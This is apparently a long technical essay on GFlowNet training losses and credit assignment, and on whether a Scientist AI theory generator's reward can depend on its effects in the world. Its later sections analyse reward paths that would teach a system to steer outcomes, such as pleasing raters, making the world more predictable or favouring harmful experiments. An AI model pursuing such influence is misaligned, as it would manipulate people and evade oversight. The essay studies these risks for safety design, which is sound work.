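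The optimum of the training objective determines the probabilities a network produces but not how it computes them. Two networks with different internal workings can produce the same probabilities on every training dataset and different probabilities on a new kind of dataset. A generator that accepts data from its users will regularly receive such datasets.

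## Following the credit to each building step

A theory generator receives its reward only when it stops building, but training has to adjust every choice it made. Suppose a generator adds ten causes and the resulting theory fits the data badly. The first cause may have been wrong, or the first nine may have been right and the tenth spoiled the theory. The reward is a single number, so it doesn't distinguish these cases. Working out how much each step contributed is called credit assignment. It bears on whether the generator is an agent, because learning to make early choices based on their later results is one ingredient of pursuing a goal.

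### Four balance losses

GFlowNet researchers mostly use four losses. Each compares two estimates of the same flow by squaring the log of their ratio, so the loss is zero only when the estimates agree.

- Flow matching compares the flow into a state s with the flow out of it: (log [flow into s / flow out of s])².
- Detailed balance compares the two descriptions of a single step from s to s′: (log [F(s) × P_F(s′ | s) / (F(s′) × P_B(s | s′))])².
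- Trajectory balance compares the two descriptions of a whole route to a finished object x: (log [Z × P_F(route) / (R(x) × P_B(route | x))])². Here P_F(route) is the product of the forward probabilities along the route, and P_B(route | x) is the product of the backward ones.
- Sub-trajectory balance does the same for any stretch of a route, from a state s to a later state t: (log [F(s) × P_F(stretch) / (F(t) × P_B(stretch | t))])².

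In every case, the reward R(x) replaces the flow into a finished object, and the evidence enters only there. Emmanuel Bengio and colleagues introduced flow matching in the first GFlowNet paper, modelling it on temporal-difference learning, an RL method that corrects each prediction towards the next one.

The losses differ in how quickly a change in reward affects the early choices. Suppose the four-theory generator is perfectly trained, with flows of 4 for "A", 5 for "B", 4 for "both" and 10 at the start, and stores a separate number for every state and step. New data then double the reward of "both" to 8. Under detailed balance, only the step of stopping at "both" is now out of balance, so the first update changes only the flow of that state. This puts the steps into "both" out of balance, and the second update changes the flows of "A" and "B" and the choices made there. Only the third update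 changes the choice between A and B at the start. Yoshua Bengio and colleagues warned in 2021 that flow matching and detailed balance would need many updates to pass an error back to the early steps, especially on long routes. A neural network shortens the delay somewhat, because states share parameters and a correction at one affects others.

Trajectory balance removes the delay. The loss on either route to "both" is now (log ½)², or 0.48, and a single update adjusts Z and every choice on the route. But it adjusts them all in the same direction, even those that were already correct. In the correct new generator, Z is 14, the probability of adding B first is still 7/14, and the probability of adding A after B rises from 0.4 to 0.57. An update on the route "B, then A" raises both probabilities, so later updates on other routes have to undo the unnecessary increase in the probability of adding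 B first.

*Learning GFlowNets from partial episodes for improved convergence and stability* (Madan, Rector-Brooks and colleagues, 2022) describes a trade-off between detailed balance and trajectory balance. Detailed balance gives steady updates but relies on the network's own flow estimates, which may be wrong. Trajectory balance avoids those estimates, but its updates are noisier. The paper's sub-trajectory balance method uses all stretches of a route at once and weights a stretch of n steps by λⁿ, so it approaches detailed balance as λ nears zero and trajectory balance as λ becomes very large.

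One experiment measured the noise on a grid of 64 positions by comparing updates from small batches of routes with updates from 1,024 routes. Each method's small-batch updates were compared with its own large-batch updates, and the match was worst for trajectory balance and best for detailed balance. In the middle of training, small-batch updates from sub-trajectory balance were even closer to the large-batch trajectory-balance update than small-batch updates from trajectory balance were.

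Developers can also direct credit through the backward policy. If many good theories share one component, it may help to send most of their flow through the partial theory that contains it. *Towards Understanding and Improving GFlowNet Training* (2023) does this with a guide that favours shared parts. It first fits the backward policy to the guide. It then freezes the backward policy and trains the forward policy with trajectory balance, so the finished objects still appear in proportion to their rewards.

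### A comparison from 2022 and its successors

*Trajectory balance* (Whitammer, Bengio and colleagues, 2022) introduced the loss of that name and compared it with the older losses. In one experiment, each method generated peptides, short protein sequences of up to 60 amino acids, that might kill microbes. The reward was the output of a classifier trained on 6,438 peptides known to kill microbes and 9,522 others. The researchers took the 100 sequences with the highest reward from the 2,048 that each method produced. They recorded the average reward of these 100 and their diversity, measured as the average number of edits needed to turn one sequence into another.

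Madan and colleagues repeated the comparison with their own loss and added a harder task, generating fluorescent proteins of 237 amino acids. Soft actor-critic is a standard entropy-regularized RL algorithm.

| Method | Peptide reward (diversity), 2022 paper | Peptide reward (diversity), follow-up | Protein reward, follow-up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sub-trajectory balance | – | 0.96 (42.2) | 1.18 |
| Trajectory balance | 0.85 (18.4) | 0.90 (31.4) | 0.76 |
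| Flow matching / detailed balance | 0.78 (12.6) | 0.78 (12.6) | 0.30 |
| Soft actor-critic | 0.80 (8.4) | 0.80 (8.4) | 0.23 |
| MCMC | 0.75 (12.6) | 0.75 (12.6) | 0.28 |

Flow matching and detailed balance share a row because they coincide when each sequence has only one construction route. The gap between local and longer-range losses is much wider on the long proteins, as expected if local losses assign credit slowly. The peptide results are less clear. The older methods' scores are identical in the two papers, but trajectory balance's reward is 0.05 higher in the later one, almost as much as its successor's lead of 0.06. Some of these differences presumably come from tuning. The scores also cover only the best 100 sequences, so they provide little evidence on whether a method samples in proportion to reward.

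Another experiment by Whitammer and colleagues tests that more directly. They had the methods build 120-bit strings from "words" of 1 to 10 bits and measured how well a string's probability tracked its reward. Trajectory balance did best at every word length. Flow matching improved as the words grew longer and the routes shorter, which again suggests that credit spreads slowly.

Researchers have since found problems with each of these losses. *Learning Shortest Paths with Generative Flow Networks* (2026) reports that detailed balance converged very slowly in path-finding experiments, and uses a version of trajectory balance summed over the beginnings of each route. *Rooted Absorbed Prefix Trajectory Balance with Submodular Replay for GFlowNet Training* (2026) criticizes the use of sub-trajectory balance for text-like objects, where generation can stop after any symbol. The losses for different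 stretches then push the same stopping probability toward conflicting values.

*Evaluating GFlowNet from partial episodes for stable and flexible policy-based training* uses balance over partial routes differently, to train an evaluator that estimates how far the generator's remaining choices diverge from the target at each state. The generator then learns from the evaluator by policy gradients, RL methods that adjust a policy's probabilities directly. In the four-theory example, an exact evaluator would attribute 0.205 of the untrained generator's 0.212 divergence to the first choice, 0.007 to the choice after B, and none to the choice after A, where even odds are already correct.

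### One update under REINFORCE and under trajectory balance

REINFORCE, the most basic policy-gradient method, changes the log-probability of every choice in a run in proportion to the run's reward minus a baseline, usually the average reward. Trajectory balance has an update of the same form. If Z is correct and the backward policy is fixed, it replaces the reward minus a baseline with the log of the ratio between the run's target probability and its current probability, times a constant that the learning rate can absorb.

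Take the generator that chooses evenly, with Z set to 10 and an even backward policy. Its average reward is 2.5.

| Route | Current probability | Target probability | REINFORCE multiplier | Balance multiplier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stop at once | 0.333 | 0.1 | −1.5 | −1.20 |
| A | 0.167 | 0.2 | −0.5 | +0.18 |
| B | 0.167 | 0.3 | +0.5 | +0.59 |
| A, then B | 0.167 | 0.2 | +1.5 | +0.18 |
| B, then A | 0.167 | 0.2 | +1.5 | +0.18 |

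A run that ends at A makes A less likely under REINFORCE, because A's reward of 2 is below average. The same run makes A more likely under trajectory balance, because the generator proposes A 16.7% of the time and should propose it 20% of the time. With a learning rate of 0.5, this one run moves the probability of A from 0.167 to 0.123 under REINFORCE and to 0.205 under trajectory balance.

Runs that pass through A on the way to "both" also affect the probability of ending at A. Averaged over all runs, REINFORCE makes adding A more likely and stopping there less likely. At first these changes cancel and leave the probability of ending at A unchanged, whereas the averaged balance update raises it.

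The difference is greatest at the GFlowNet optimum. The average reward there is 3, so REINFORCE has a multiplier of +1 for "both", −1 for A and −2 for the empty theory. It keeps shifting probability until the generator always proposes "both". The balance loss is zero on all five routes, so training with it does not change the generator.

This difference comes from the score, not the update rule. In *GFlowNet Training by Policy Gradients*, Niu, Wu and colleagues (2024) prove that when a generator trains on its own runs, the trajectory-balance update is a policy gradient with rewards that depend on the policy. Each step receives a penalty that grows with the probability the generator already gives it relative to the backward policy. This is another form of the equivalence with entropy-regularized RL. An evaluator who finds REINFORCE in a generator's training code therefore has to check which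 score the update multiplies.

### Learning from theories the generator did not propose

Basic REINFORCE needs runs from the current policy because its update estimates how that policy's average reward would change. The balance conditions must hold on every route, however the route was chosen, so a GFlowNet can train off-policy, on routes from another source. The solution stays the same as long as that source gives every route some chance of appearing.

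For example, a researcher could give the generator the theory "both". The backward policy takes it apart, perhaps by removing A and then B, which gives the route "B, then A". The developers' code computes the reward, compares the two sides of the balance equation and updates the network. This works even if the generator has never proposed "both" itself. *Learning Decision Trees as Amortized Structure Inference* (2025) trains a generator of decision trees partly in this way. The method stores the best trees found so far and takes them apart at random to get training routes. Reusing earlier results like this is a form of replay. According to *Generative Flow Networks*, Deleu and his co-workers trained the 2022 causal-graph generator on random batches of stored individual steps instead, using a modified detailed-balance loss.

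Replay tends to return to theories already found, so developers add exploration. The decision-tree generator usually follows its own policy but sometimes takes a uniformly random step. The probability of a random step starts at 0.1 and falls during training.

Training must cover routes to all the theories, because a generator can have zero loss on its training routes and still propose theories in the wrong proportions. Suppose training uses only routes to "both". A generator with Z equal to 4 that adds A or B first with equal probability, and then always adds the other, has zero loss on both routes, since 4 × ½ = 4 × ½. But it always proposes "both", as a reward maximizer would. *Beyond the Proxy* (2025) found a similar weakness in practice when it trained detailed, trajectory and sub-trajectory balance on fixed sets of 1,500 routes through a grid, without new sampling. All three did poorly,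 whether the routes came from a good or a bad policy.

Hu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Understanding the Training of GFlowNets*, quantify this dependence. For trajectory balance, they prove that

error ≤ c × √(2 × K × L)

The error is the sum of the KL divergences in both directions between the generator's distribution over theories and the posterior. L is the average of half the squared log ratio on the training routes, and c is the total absolute difference between the generator's route probabilities and the target ones. K, which measures coverage, is the largest ratio, over all routes, of a route's share of that difference to its share of the training samples. For the generator that chooses evenly and trains on its own runs, c is 0.467, K is 1.71 and L is 0.279, which gives a bound of 0.46. The true error is 0.38. If training never samples a route on which the two distributions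 differ, K is infinite and a small loss doesn't limit the error. A low training loss is therefore weak evidence of accuracy unless the evaluator also knows where the training routes came from, which matters most for theories the generator has missed.

A generator can lower the average loss over its own runs by correcting its errors, but also by no longer visiting the theories on which its errors are large (Dall'Antonia, Csillag and Mesquita, 2026, *Rethinking GFlowNet Training*). Standard training blocks this shortcut by treating the sampling distribution as fixed during each update. With the full gradient, which also accounts for how the update changes that distribution, the generator would learn to avoid a theory it already proposes far too rarely.

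Their method reverses the omitted term so that the generator visits neglected routes more often. It does this only for routes with too little probability, because reinforcing errors in both directions would make over-proposed theories even more likely. They prove in a simplified model that the method has the same solution as trajectory balance, and they report faster convergence on standard benchmarks.

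Off-policy training also limits users' influence on a generator. If its developers keep training it after release and fill the replay store with theories that users liked, then under a balance loss with full coverage, this changes which theories the network gets right first but not the target, which depends only on the reward. But if training covers only the users' favourites, the network is no longer guaranteed to reach that target, as when training used only routes to "both".

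### Lookahead and tree search

The trained generator chooses its early steps partly for what they make possible later. It adds A first 40% of the time, although the theory A alone should appear only 20% of the time. The other 20% is there because A can also lead to "both". The flow of 4 through "A" is a forecast of reachable reward, similar to a chess program's estimate of how good a position is. If planning means choosing steps according to forecasts of their results, a GFlowNet plans, though it learns the forecasts during training and makes each choice in a single pass through the network.

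Researchers have also added explicit lookahead. Morozov, Tiapkin and colleagues (2024), in *Improving GFlowNets with Monte Carlo Tree Search*, adapted a method of the kind that game-playing programs such as AlphaGo use. Before each building step, the search repeats four operations:

1. It walks from the current state through the part of the tree explored so far, mostly choosing steps with high estimated worth and sometimes choosing at random.
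2. At the edge of the explored part, it adds the possible next states and takes the network's estimates of their worth.
3. It carries these estimates back along the path, using the soft-value calculation to update the worth of each step.
4. When the rounds run out, it converts the worths at the current state into probabilities and samples the next step.

Suppose the network underestimates the worth of adding A first, at log 2 instead of log 4, while its other estimates are correct. Without search, it would stop at once with probability 1/8, add A with 2/8 and add B with 5/8. Searching one step past A reveals two options, each worth log 2, which combine to log(2 + 2) = log 4. The probabilities then become 0.1, 0.4 and 0.5, which are correct.

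A chess search looks for the best move, so it would rate A and B equally, since each can lead to the highest reward of 4. The search here adds up the rewards reachable after each step and returns a distribution. Because each building step has a fixed result, the program can simulate any route exactly.

The researchers tested the search on four-dimensional grids, where they could calculate the target exactly. With search, the RL algorithm SoftDQN needed fewer training runs to bring its samples close to the target. Using search in both training and sampling gave the best results, but a network trained with search also did better when sampling without it. On bit strings, with up to about 2 × 10^22 states, the researchers used search only when sampling. The match between probability and reward improved in all four configurations, though sometimes only slightly, and was better than with sub-trajectory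 balance in three. The search used only the network's estimates, never the reward. These are small artificial problems, and the results do not show how much search would help a generator of scientific theories.

Bengio's claim that the AI Scientist "does not plan" is therefore too strong if it covers the steps of building a theory. But better lookahead during those steps makes the generator a more accurate sampler, which brings it closer to the posterior if its reward is correct, whereas it makes a reward maximizer better at getting the highest reward. The danger people associate with planning comes from forecasts about the outside world, such as how a reader will react. Here the generator forecasts only which theories it can still build.

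### Where the credit stops

In all four losses, credit starts at R(x) and passes back to the building steps. Nothing that happens after the generator finishes its theory appears in the formulas. A researcher may read "both", believe it, order an experiment and win a prize for the result, but this doesn't change any balance loss or make any building step more likely.

Developers can also assign credit earlier by scoring partial theories as well as finished ones. Hu and colleagues discuss a forward-looking version in which a state's flow is its own reward times a factor that the network learns. "A" has a reward of 2 and a flow of 4, so the network has to learn only the remaining factor of 2, which accounts for the states that come after "A". This speeds up learning, but credit still stops at the finished theory.

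Credit would extend beyond the theory itself if the reward depended on what happened after the theory was proposed. Suppose the developers multiply each theory's reward by the number of follow-up experiments that its readers order, and "both" leads to two experiments while each of the others leads to one. The rewards are then 1, 2, 3 and 8, as when the new data doubled the reward of "both". The generator learns to add B after A with probability 0.67 instead of 0.5, and it proposes "both" 57% of the time. Credit for the experiments now reaches the steps that choose the theory's causes, although no state in the generator represents an experiment. An evaluator who examined only the loss functions would miss this change, because they stay the same, but could find it in the code that computes the reward.

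## Finding out what the reward depends on

To check whether credit reaches beyond the finished theory, an evaluator can follow each input to the reward back to its source and ask whether anything the generator releases can change it:

1. List everything that the reward code reads, including datasets, other trained models and numbers that people enter.
2. Find out what produced each item, and repeat until the trail ends either at something fixed before training or at the generator's own output.
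3. If a trail ends at the generator's output, note whether it runs through the outside world, such as a laboratory or a reader, or stays inside the computer.
4. Check whether an output's effect counts towards its own reward or only changes the rewards of later outputs.

The last step matters most. If an output merely changes later rewards, the generator adapts to the change. If the reward pays for the effect, training teaches the generator to cause it. Five common arrangements give different answers:

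| Source of the reward | Can released outputs change it? | Does an output earn credit for its effects? |
|---|---|---|
| Prior and likelihood on a fixed dataset | No | No |
| A scoring model trained once | No | No |
| A scoring model retrained on tested proposals | Yes, in later rounds | Only through a bonus for uncertainty, if there is one |
| Expected information gain | Yes, once people run the experiments | Yes, for predicted effects |
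| Ratings or results after release | Yes | Yes |

### Prior and likelihood on a fixed dataset

In the simplest arrangement, the reward code scores a theory using only the theory, a prior and a dataset that scientists collected before training. The four theories' rewards stay at 1, 2, 3 and 4 whatever people do after reading the theories, so training cannot favour a theory for what it leads people to do.

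Bengio and colleagues rest much of their 2025 case on this point. They argue that an RL agent can alter the real world to raise its reward, whereas Scientist AI optimizes its objective by "modifying only its internal parameters". Its environment is a static dataset and a prior. They say it also differs from an RL agent that trains in a simulation, partly because of the "absence of an explicit reward signal" and because it keeps many hypotheses, stores nothing between queries and answers questions of any type.

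Training Scientist AI changes only its network's parameters, but the same is true of training a chess program or training a chatbot on human ratings. Scientist AI differs from them in whether the numbers that drive those changes depend on what the system did in the world.

The claim about the reward signal conflicts with the same paper's description of a GFlowNet, which "samples objects proportionally to a reward function". If developers train the theory generator as a GFlowNet, the reward appears in every balance loss. The two statements agree only if "reward signal" means a reward that depends on real-world outcomes, which is the paper's wording elsewhere in the section. The argument then supports the narrower conclusion that the generator has a reward, but nothing it releases can change that reward.

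The reward can change even when the dataset is fixed. Exact likelihoods often take too much computation, so Bengio and colleagues suggest that the inference machine, the network that answers questions, could estimate them. They also propose training this network on synthetic data from theories that the generator samples. Together, these proposals create a loop in which the generator's samples affect its own reward. Suppose the generator rarely proposes "both", so the inference machine sees few examples of it and estimates half its true likelihood. The reward for "both" falls from 4 to 2, and even a perfectly trained generator then proposes it 25% of the time instead of 40%. The loop can entrench such an error, though it gives the generator no influence over people. Calculating exact likelihoods for a sample of theories would expose the error.

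### A learned scoring model and its mistakes

When no formula gives the score, developers train a model on measured examples and use its predictions as the reward. If they then freeze the model, the generator's outputs cannot change it, but any errors in its predictions become part of the generator's target.

Suppose the scoring model gives theory A a reward of 20 instead of 2. The rewards are now 1, 20, 3 and 4, so the GFlowNet outputs A 20 times out of 28, or 71% of the time. A reward maximizer always outputs A. Someone who draws several theories from the GFlowNet will get "both" in about one draw in seven, and can compare it with A.

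The maximizer does better than the GFlowNet when the scoring model makes many small errors. Suppose there are thirty candidate causes instead of two, and the scoring model wrongly gives a reward of 0.1 to each of a thousand worthless theories. Each scores a fortieth as much as "both", so the maximizer outputs none of them. But their rewards add up to 100, while those of the four real candidates add up to 10, so the GFlowNet outputs a worthless theory 91% of the time. Raising the reward exponent reduces this problem but makes a single large error more harmful.

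Bengio and colleagues call high scores that exist only in a model "false treasures". They attribute these scores to overconfident models that rely on one explanation of the data, and propose averaging over many explanations instead.

In *Biological Sequence Design with GFlowNets*, Jain, Bengio and colleagues (2022) used a GFlowNet to design fluorescent proteins. Their scoring model learned from 5,000 variants of a single jellyfish protein, all of middling brightness. After one round, the GFlowNet's best proposals had an average score of 0.05, as did those from DynaPPO, an RL method for designing sequences. COMs, which improves known sequences using a conservative scoring model, reached 0.831. The researchers attribute the low scores to peaks in the learned score that the true score lacks. They corrected these results after publication and warn that they depend on how the scoring model was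 initialized, but reward matching did not protect the GFlowNet from the false peaks here.

The same GFlowNet method scored 0.84 on eight-letter DNA sequences, compared with 0.74 for COMs and 0.58 for DynaPPO. In that task, the scoring model had been trained on half of all possible sequences. *Improved Off-policy Reinforcement Learning in Biological Sequence Design* (2024) tries to get both advantages by combining a GFlowNet, which finds novel sequences, with a constrained search, which handles unfamiliar ones better.

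### Testing proposals and retraining the score

A frozen scoring model keeps its mistakes, whereas a loop that tests the generator's proposals can correct them. Jain and colleagues built such a loop to find peptides that kill microbes, starting from 3,219 peptides that do and 4,611 that do not. They ran ten rounds of the following steps:

1. Train the scoring model on all the measurements so far.
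2. Train the GFlowNet on a reward that combines the predicted score with the model's uncertainty.
3. Take 1,000 new sequences from the GFlowNet and test them.
4. Add the results to the dataset.

The GFlowNet's best 100 peptides had an average score of 0.932, against 0.938 for DynaPPO's, a difference within the margin of error. The GFlowNet's peptides differed much more from one another, with a diversity of 22.3 against 12.1, and from the starting data. The whole loop was simulated, with a classifier in place of the laboratory. The classifier was trained on peptides that the generator never saw, and its accuracy was at most 89%. The experiment shows that the loop can produce varied candidates, but not that they would kill real microbes.

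In this arrangement the reward does depend on the generator, because the generator's proposals in one round determine what the scoring model learns for the next. Suppose again that the score for A is 20 instead of 2. The influence is helpful in this case, because the generator proposes A 71% of the time, the laboratory finds that A is worth only 2, and after retraining the generator proposes it 20% of the time.

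The loop by itself does not train the generator to exploit its influence on later rewards. Within a round, the reward is a fixed function of the sequence, and no term credits a proposal for changing the rewards in the next round.

The uncertainty bonus weakens this separation slightly. In the main version of the reward, the developers add 0.1 times the scoring model's uncertainty to the predicted score, because the model could learn something from a test of an uncertain sequence. The bonus therefore rewards an expected later effect. It seems to help, since without it the score fell to 0.909 and diversity to 16.4. The bonus makes sense only if a test follows, so it would be a mistake in a theory generator whose samples people read as beliefs, where it would favour the theories with the least reliable scores.

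Developers can also credit later effects by choosing between whole loops. If they run eight versions of a loop for ten rounds and keep the one with the best final measurements, they select for effects that build up over the rounds, even though no loss function includes them.

The code that runs after sampling needs checking too. Jain and colleagues drew five times as many candidates as they needed and kept the 20% with the highest predicted scores. With the four theories, this rule would keep only "both", which scores highest and makes up 40% of the samples. Even a perfect posterior sampler would behave like a reward maximizer after this filtering.

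### Rewarding informative experiments

In their 2025 proposal, Bengio and colleagues describe research as a cycle in which Scientist AI uses its distribution over theories to sample informative experiments, people carry them out, and the new data update the distribution. A separate GFlowNet would generate the experiments, sampling each one with a probability that increases with its expected information gain, the average amount by which the result should reduce uncertainty about the theories.

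To train it, the developers would repeatedly sample an experiment, then a theory from the posterior, then a result the theory predicts. For each sample, they would divide the result's probability under that theory by its probability averaged over all theories, and take the log. The average of these logs for an experiment is its information gain. A second network learns to estimate the information gain from the experiment's description, so calculating the reward takes little compute.

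For example, suppose a test shows for certain whether cause A matters, and the posterior gives a total probability of 0.6 to theories that include A. If the sampled theory is "both", the test is positive and the log ratio is log(1/0.6) = 0.511. If the theory is B alone, the test is negative and the log ratio is log(1/0.4) = 0.916. The average is 0.6 × 0.511 + 0.4 × 0.916 = 0.673. The same calculation for a test of B gives 0.611. With these values as rewards, the GFlowNet would propose the test of A 52% of the time and the test of B 48%.

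A coin toss is less predictable than either test, with an entropy of 0.693, but its information gain is zero because every theory predicts the same odds. If the developers rewarded unpredictable results instead of informative ones, the generator would favour coin tosses.

This reward is calculated only from the model's own theories and predictions, without any real results. But experiments affect the world, and the generator favours them for their predicted effects on what Scientist AI will believe. Information gain does not measure harm, so deliberately infecting volunteers might score higher than observing patients. Bengio and colleagues propose using another instance of Scientist AI to block dangerous or unethical experiments. They also warn that a system might tamper with its sources of information, and suggest excluding such tampering from the experiments it can consider.

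The risk would be greater if developers replaced expected information gain with the gain they measured after real experiments. The generator would then be rewarded for anything that shifted the model's beliefs, including bad readings from a faulty instrument.

### Ratings and results after release

Developers often train chatbots on human ratings. Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026) argue in *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* that this rewards outputs for their effects on the people who judge them, which creates pressure to steer the world instead of answering honestly.

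If developers multiplied each theory's reward by its average rating, the generator would learn to propose popular theories more often, just as it did when the multiplier was the number of follow-up experiments. If the generator also chose each theory's wording, training would favour wordings that please readers.

Rewarding accuracy after release may be less safe than it seems. Bengio and colleagues noted in 2025 that a system that maximizes the long-term accuracy of its predictions may benefit from making the world more predictable. For instance, a theory about a market could become accurate because traders read it and act on it.

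Ratings can inform a generator without serving as a reward. In the 2026 design, developers record people's claims as events the model has to explain. The record "this reader rated 'both' highly" changes the posterior only if that rating is more likely under some theories than others. If the rating is twice as likely when "both" is true as when it is false, the probability of "both" rises from 40% to 57%. If readers give high ratings to any theory they enjoy, true or not, the probability stays at 40%.

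### Consequence-invariance

Bengio and colleagues turn these distinctions into a rule for training the Predictor, the part of their 2026 design that assigns probabilities to hypotheses. They call training consequence-invariant if it never selects a model based on the effects that its deployed outputs have on the world. Under their Requirement 3.36, the training objective, the update rule and the rule for choosing which saved version of the network to keep may not reward, penalize, rank or select a Predictor because of the "realized, predicted, or desired" consequences of deploying its answers.

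A theory generator would satisfy the same rule if it learned from a fixed dataset or a frozen scoring model, but not if it learned from ratings. An experiment generator that learns from expected information gain would also break the rule, because its reward is a predicted consequence of carrying out its suggestions. This is consistent with the design, because the rule covers only the Predictor, but a safety argument that relies on the rule does not apply to an experiment generator.

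The rule allows the Predictor to forecast its own effects. Under Requirement 3.28, it must be able to answer questions such as "How likely is a follow-up experiment if the system publishes a probability of 40% for 'both'?" Training treats the published number as an intervention, as though an experimenter had set it. Publishing the number may change the forecast of what researchers do next, but it doesn't count as evidence about which causes produced the existing data. The training signal also must not pass back through the published number, because the network could then reduce its error by publishing whatever made the future easier to predict.

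The researchers also define consequence invariance mathematically. Training is consequence-invariant if it treats a Predictor and its relabelled counterpart alike under any relabelling of possible futures that leaves the past and all prior probabilities unchanged. One such relabelling swaps heads and tails for a fair coin that has not been tossed. An objective that rewards heads is not consequence-invariant, because the swap changes the reward.

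If a point moves left or right along a line, and publishing a forecast of "right" makes a step to the right more likely, a Predictor with this symmetry is unchanged by swapping left and right. It cannot steer the point to +5 from both sides, because its mirror image would steer the point to −5. It could still steer the point to 0, which the swap leaves in place. Bengio and colleagues acknowledge this gap. They require the symmetry only of the training process, since an imperfect Predictor will almost certainly have some lopsided errors. They also concede that the symmetry is difficult to certify from behaviour alone, so an evaluator needs to see how the developers train the system.

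### Whether the next training run reopens the loop

A dataset stays fixed only during one training run. Suppose a generator proposes "both", researchers run experiments because of it, and the developers add the results to the dataset for the next run. The generator's output has then changed its successor's rewards. One could object that the designers have only slowed the feedback loop from once per round to once per training run.

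Bengio and colleagues allow later observations to be used only as ordinary evidence, in a larger dataset for a future run. Their reply to the objection is that attempts to influence future data are "unrewarded by the current training signal". The run that produced the output has ended, and nothing in it rewarded the generator for the experiments that followed. The next run favours theories that explain the larger dataset, whatever prompted the observations.

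This is a good answer for the training updates, but what else the developers carry over also matters. Suppose a generator wrongly proposes theory A too rarely, so nobody tests A. A new network trained to match the posterior would give A its proper probability, and researchers would start testing it. If the developers instead continue with the old network and train it mostly on its own proposals, the error can persist from run to run, because the network rarely proposes A and so rarely gets the training on A that would correct it.

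Developers' choices can also select generators for their effects in the world. Requirement 3.36 forbids developers to choose between saved versions of a network based on results after deployment, but it does not mention settings, such as network size, that they carry over from one run to the next. A company might also drop every line of generators whose theories didn't sell. Choosing one of eight versions by its results after deployment provides only three bits of selection, far less than training does, but it still selects for effects in the world.

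Selective reporting can distort the next dataset even if the developers do everything right. Suppose a positive test result is twice as likely under "both" as under any other theory, and a negative result is half as likely. Researchers run 15 tests and get 5 positive and 10 negative results. If they record them all, the probability of "both" falls from 40% to 2%. If they record only the positive results, it rises to 96%, and the next generator will propose the theory even more often. Bengio and colleagues assume that nobody selects data to bring about a particular effect, and they do not analyze such attacks. Testing the theories a generator proposes is not a problem as long as the dataset includes every result and the likelihood accounts for how researchers chose the tests.

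### Whether good science needs a system that acts

Keeping the reward separate from the world is a disadvantage if science depends on acting in the world. *Generative Flow Networks* cites the statistician George Box, who described research as alternating between making predictions from hypotheses and inferring hypotheses from new observations. A system that only reads a fixed dataset completes only one round of this process. Some causal theories fit the same observations equally well, and only an experiment can distinguish them. On this view, a generator that cannot act will do science poorly, and developers will eventually turn it into an agent.

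The designers reply that the system can choose experiments without carrying them out. Jain and colleagues argued in 2023 that a GFlowNet's posterior over causal models can be used to estimate information gain and so help choose experiments. In the 2025 proposal, people run the experiments that the system samples. In the peptide loop, the generator already only proposes sequences, and a separate program tests them.

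The reply shows that a theory generator does not need to act, but the protection this offers depends on the people who check its proposals. As Jain and colleagues point out, laboratories can make 10,000 to a million peptides at a time, while chemists still make small molecules mostly by hand. A chemist who makes each molecule can refuse one that looks dangerous. Nobody can examine a million peptides, and a person who approves every batch without checking it adds no protection.

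The reply also works best for experiments that are informative on their own. Suppose scientists must build an instrument before they can test A. Building it reveals nothing about A or B, so its expected information gain is zero, and a generator that scores each experiment separately would never suggest it. People could notice the need for the instrument and plan the work themselves. Alternatively, the developers could reward whole research programmes for their total expected information gain. The generator would then learn to propose early steps because of the later experiments they make possible, and its planning would extend beyond building theories to laboratory work.

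## Checking what the trained generator samples

The argument that a theory generator only samples from the posterior applies to a network at the exact optimum of its training objective, which real networks don't reach. Developers know the reward, so they can measure how far a network is from that optimum, at least on the theories they think to check.

### A generator of causal graphs

In *Bayesian Structure Learning with Generative Flow Networks*, Deleu, Góis and colleagues (2022) tested DAG-GFlowNet, the causal-graph generator described earlier, on problems small enough to solve exactly. Its states are directed acyclic graphs (DAGs, or causal graphs without loops), and each action adds one arrow or stops.

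The program's mask blocks any arrow that would close a loop. To find these arrows, the program keeps a table of which variables lead to which others. If the graph contains A → B and B → C, the table shows that A leads to C, so the program blocks C → A as well as B → A and C → B. Updating the table after each new arrow is quick. Blocked arrows have probability zero, so the generator cannot propose a graph with a loop, even if it was badly trained. DiBS, a competing method that discourages loops without forbidding them, produced loops in 1.5% of its graphs on real data.

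The reward is the prior probability of the graph times its marginal likelihood, which is the probability of the data averaged over the possible strengths of the causal effects. The log of the reward is a sum of one score per variable, and each score depends only on that variable and its direct causes. After adding an arrow into B, the program therefore only has to recompute B's score.

Every partial graph is itself a theory, so the flow through a graph G is its reward divided by the probability of stopping there. This lets the researchers write detailed balance without any flows. For a step from G to G′, training aims for

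R(G′) × P_B(G | G′) × P_F(stop | G) = R(G) × P_F(G′ | G) × P_F(stop | G′)

In the four-theory example, for the step from the empty theory to A, the left side is 2 × 1 × 0.1 and the right side is 1 × 0.4 × 0.5, so both equal 0.2.

There are 29,281 possible graphs with five variables, and a computer can score them all. For each of 20 random five-variable models, Deleu and colleagues drew 100 observations and trained the generator on them. They compared the generator's probabilities with the exact ones for three features: an arrow between two variables, a chain of arrows between them, and one variable belonging to the other's Markov blanket (the variables that, once known, make all the rest irrelevant to predicting it). The two sets of probabilities were strongly correlated for all three.

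This is good evidence for small problems, but it concerns features of graphs, not the probabilities of whole graphs. A generator can match the features and still be far off on whole graphs. In the four-theory example, the posterior probability that A matters is 0.6 and that B matters is 0.7. A generator that proposes "both" 60% of the time, B alone 10%, neither 30% and A alone never would match both figures. Checking chains and Markov blankets exposes some of these errors, but not necessarily all.

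The researchers also used measurements of 11 proteins in 853 immune cells. The reference was a graph of 17 arrows that biologists had proposed for these proteins, though it may not be complete or realistic. In the table below, distance is the average number of arrows one would have to add, remove or reverse to reach the reference. The last column measures how well a method ranks true arrows above false ones, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. MC³ is a form of MCMC.

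| Method | Average arrows | Distance from reference | Ranking of arrows |
|---|---|---|---|
| MC³ | 10.96 | 22.66 | 0.508 |
| Bootstrap GES | 11.11 | 23.07 | 0.548 |
| BCD Nets | 4.14 | 18.14 | 0.510 |
| DAG-GFlowNet | 11.25 | 22.88 | 0.541 |

BCD Nets comes closest to the reference mainly because it proposes few arrows. A graph with no arrows would be only 17 changes from the reference, closer than any method here. The rankings are all near chance. These results don't show whether DAG-GFlowNet samples from the posterior, because a perfect sampler would do just as badly if the data were uninformative or the reference wrong. More encouragingly, DAG-GFlowNet proposed many different high-scoring graphs, as the MCMC methods did, while BCD Nets returned only two distinct graphs in 1,000 samples.

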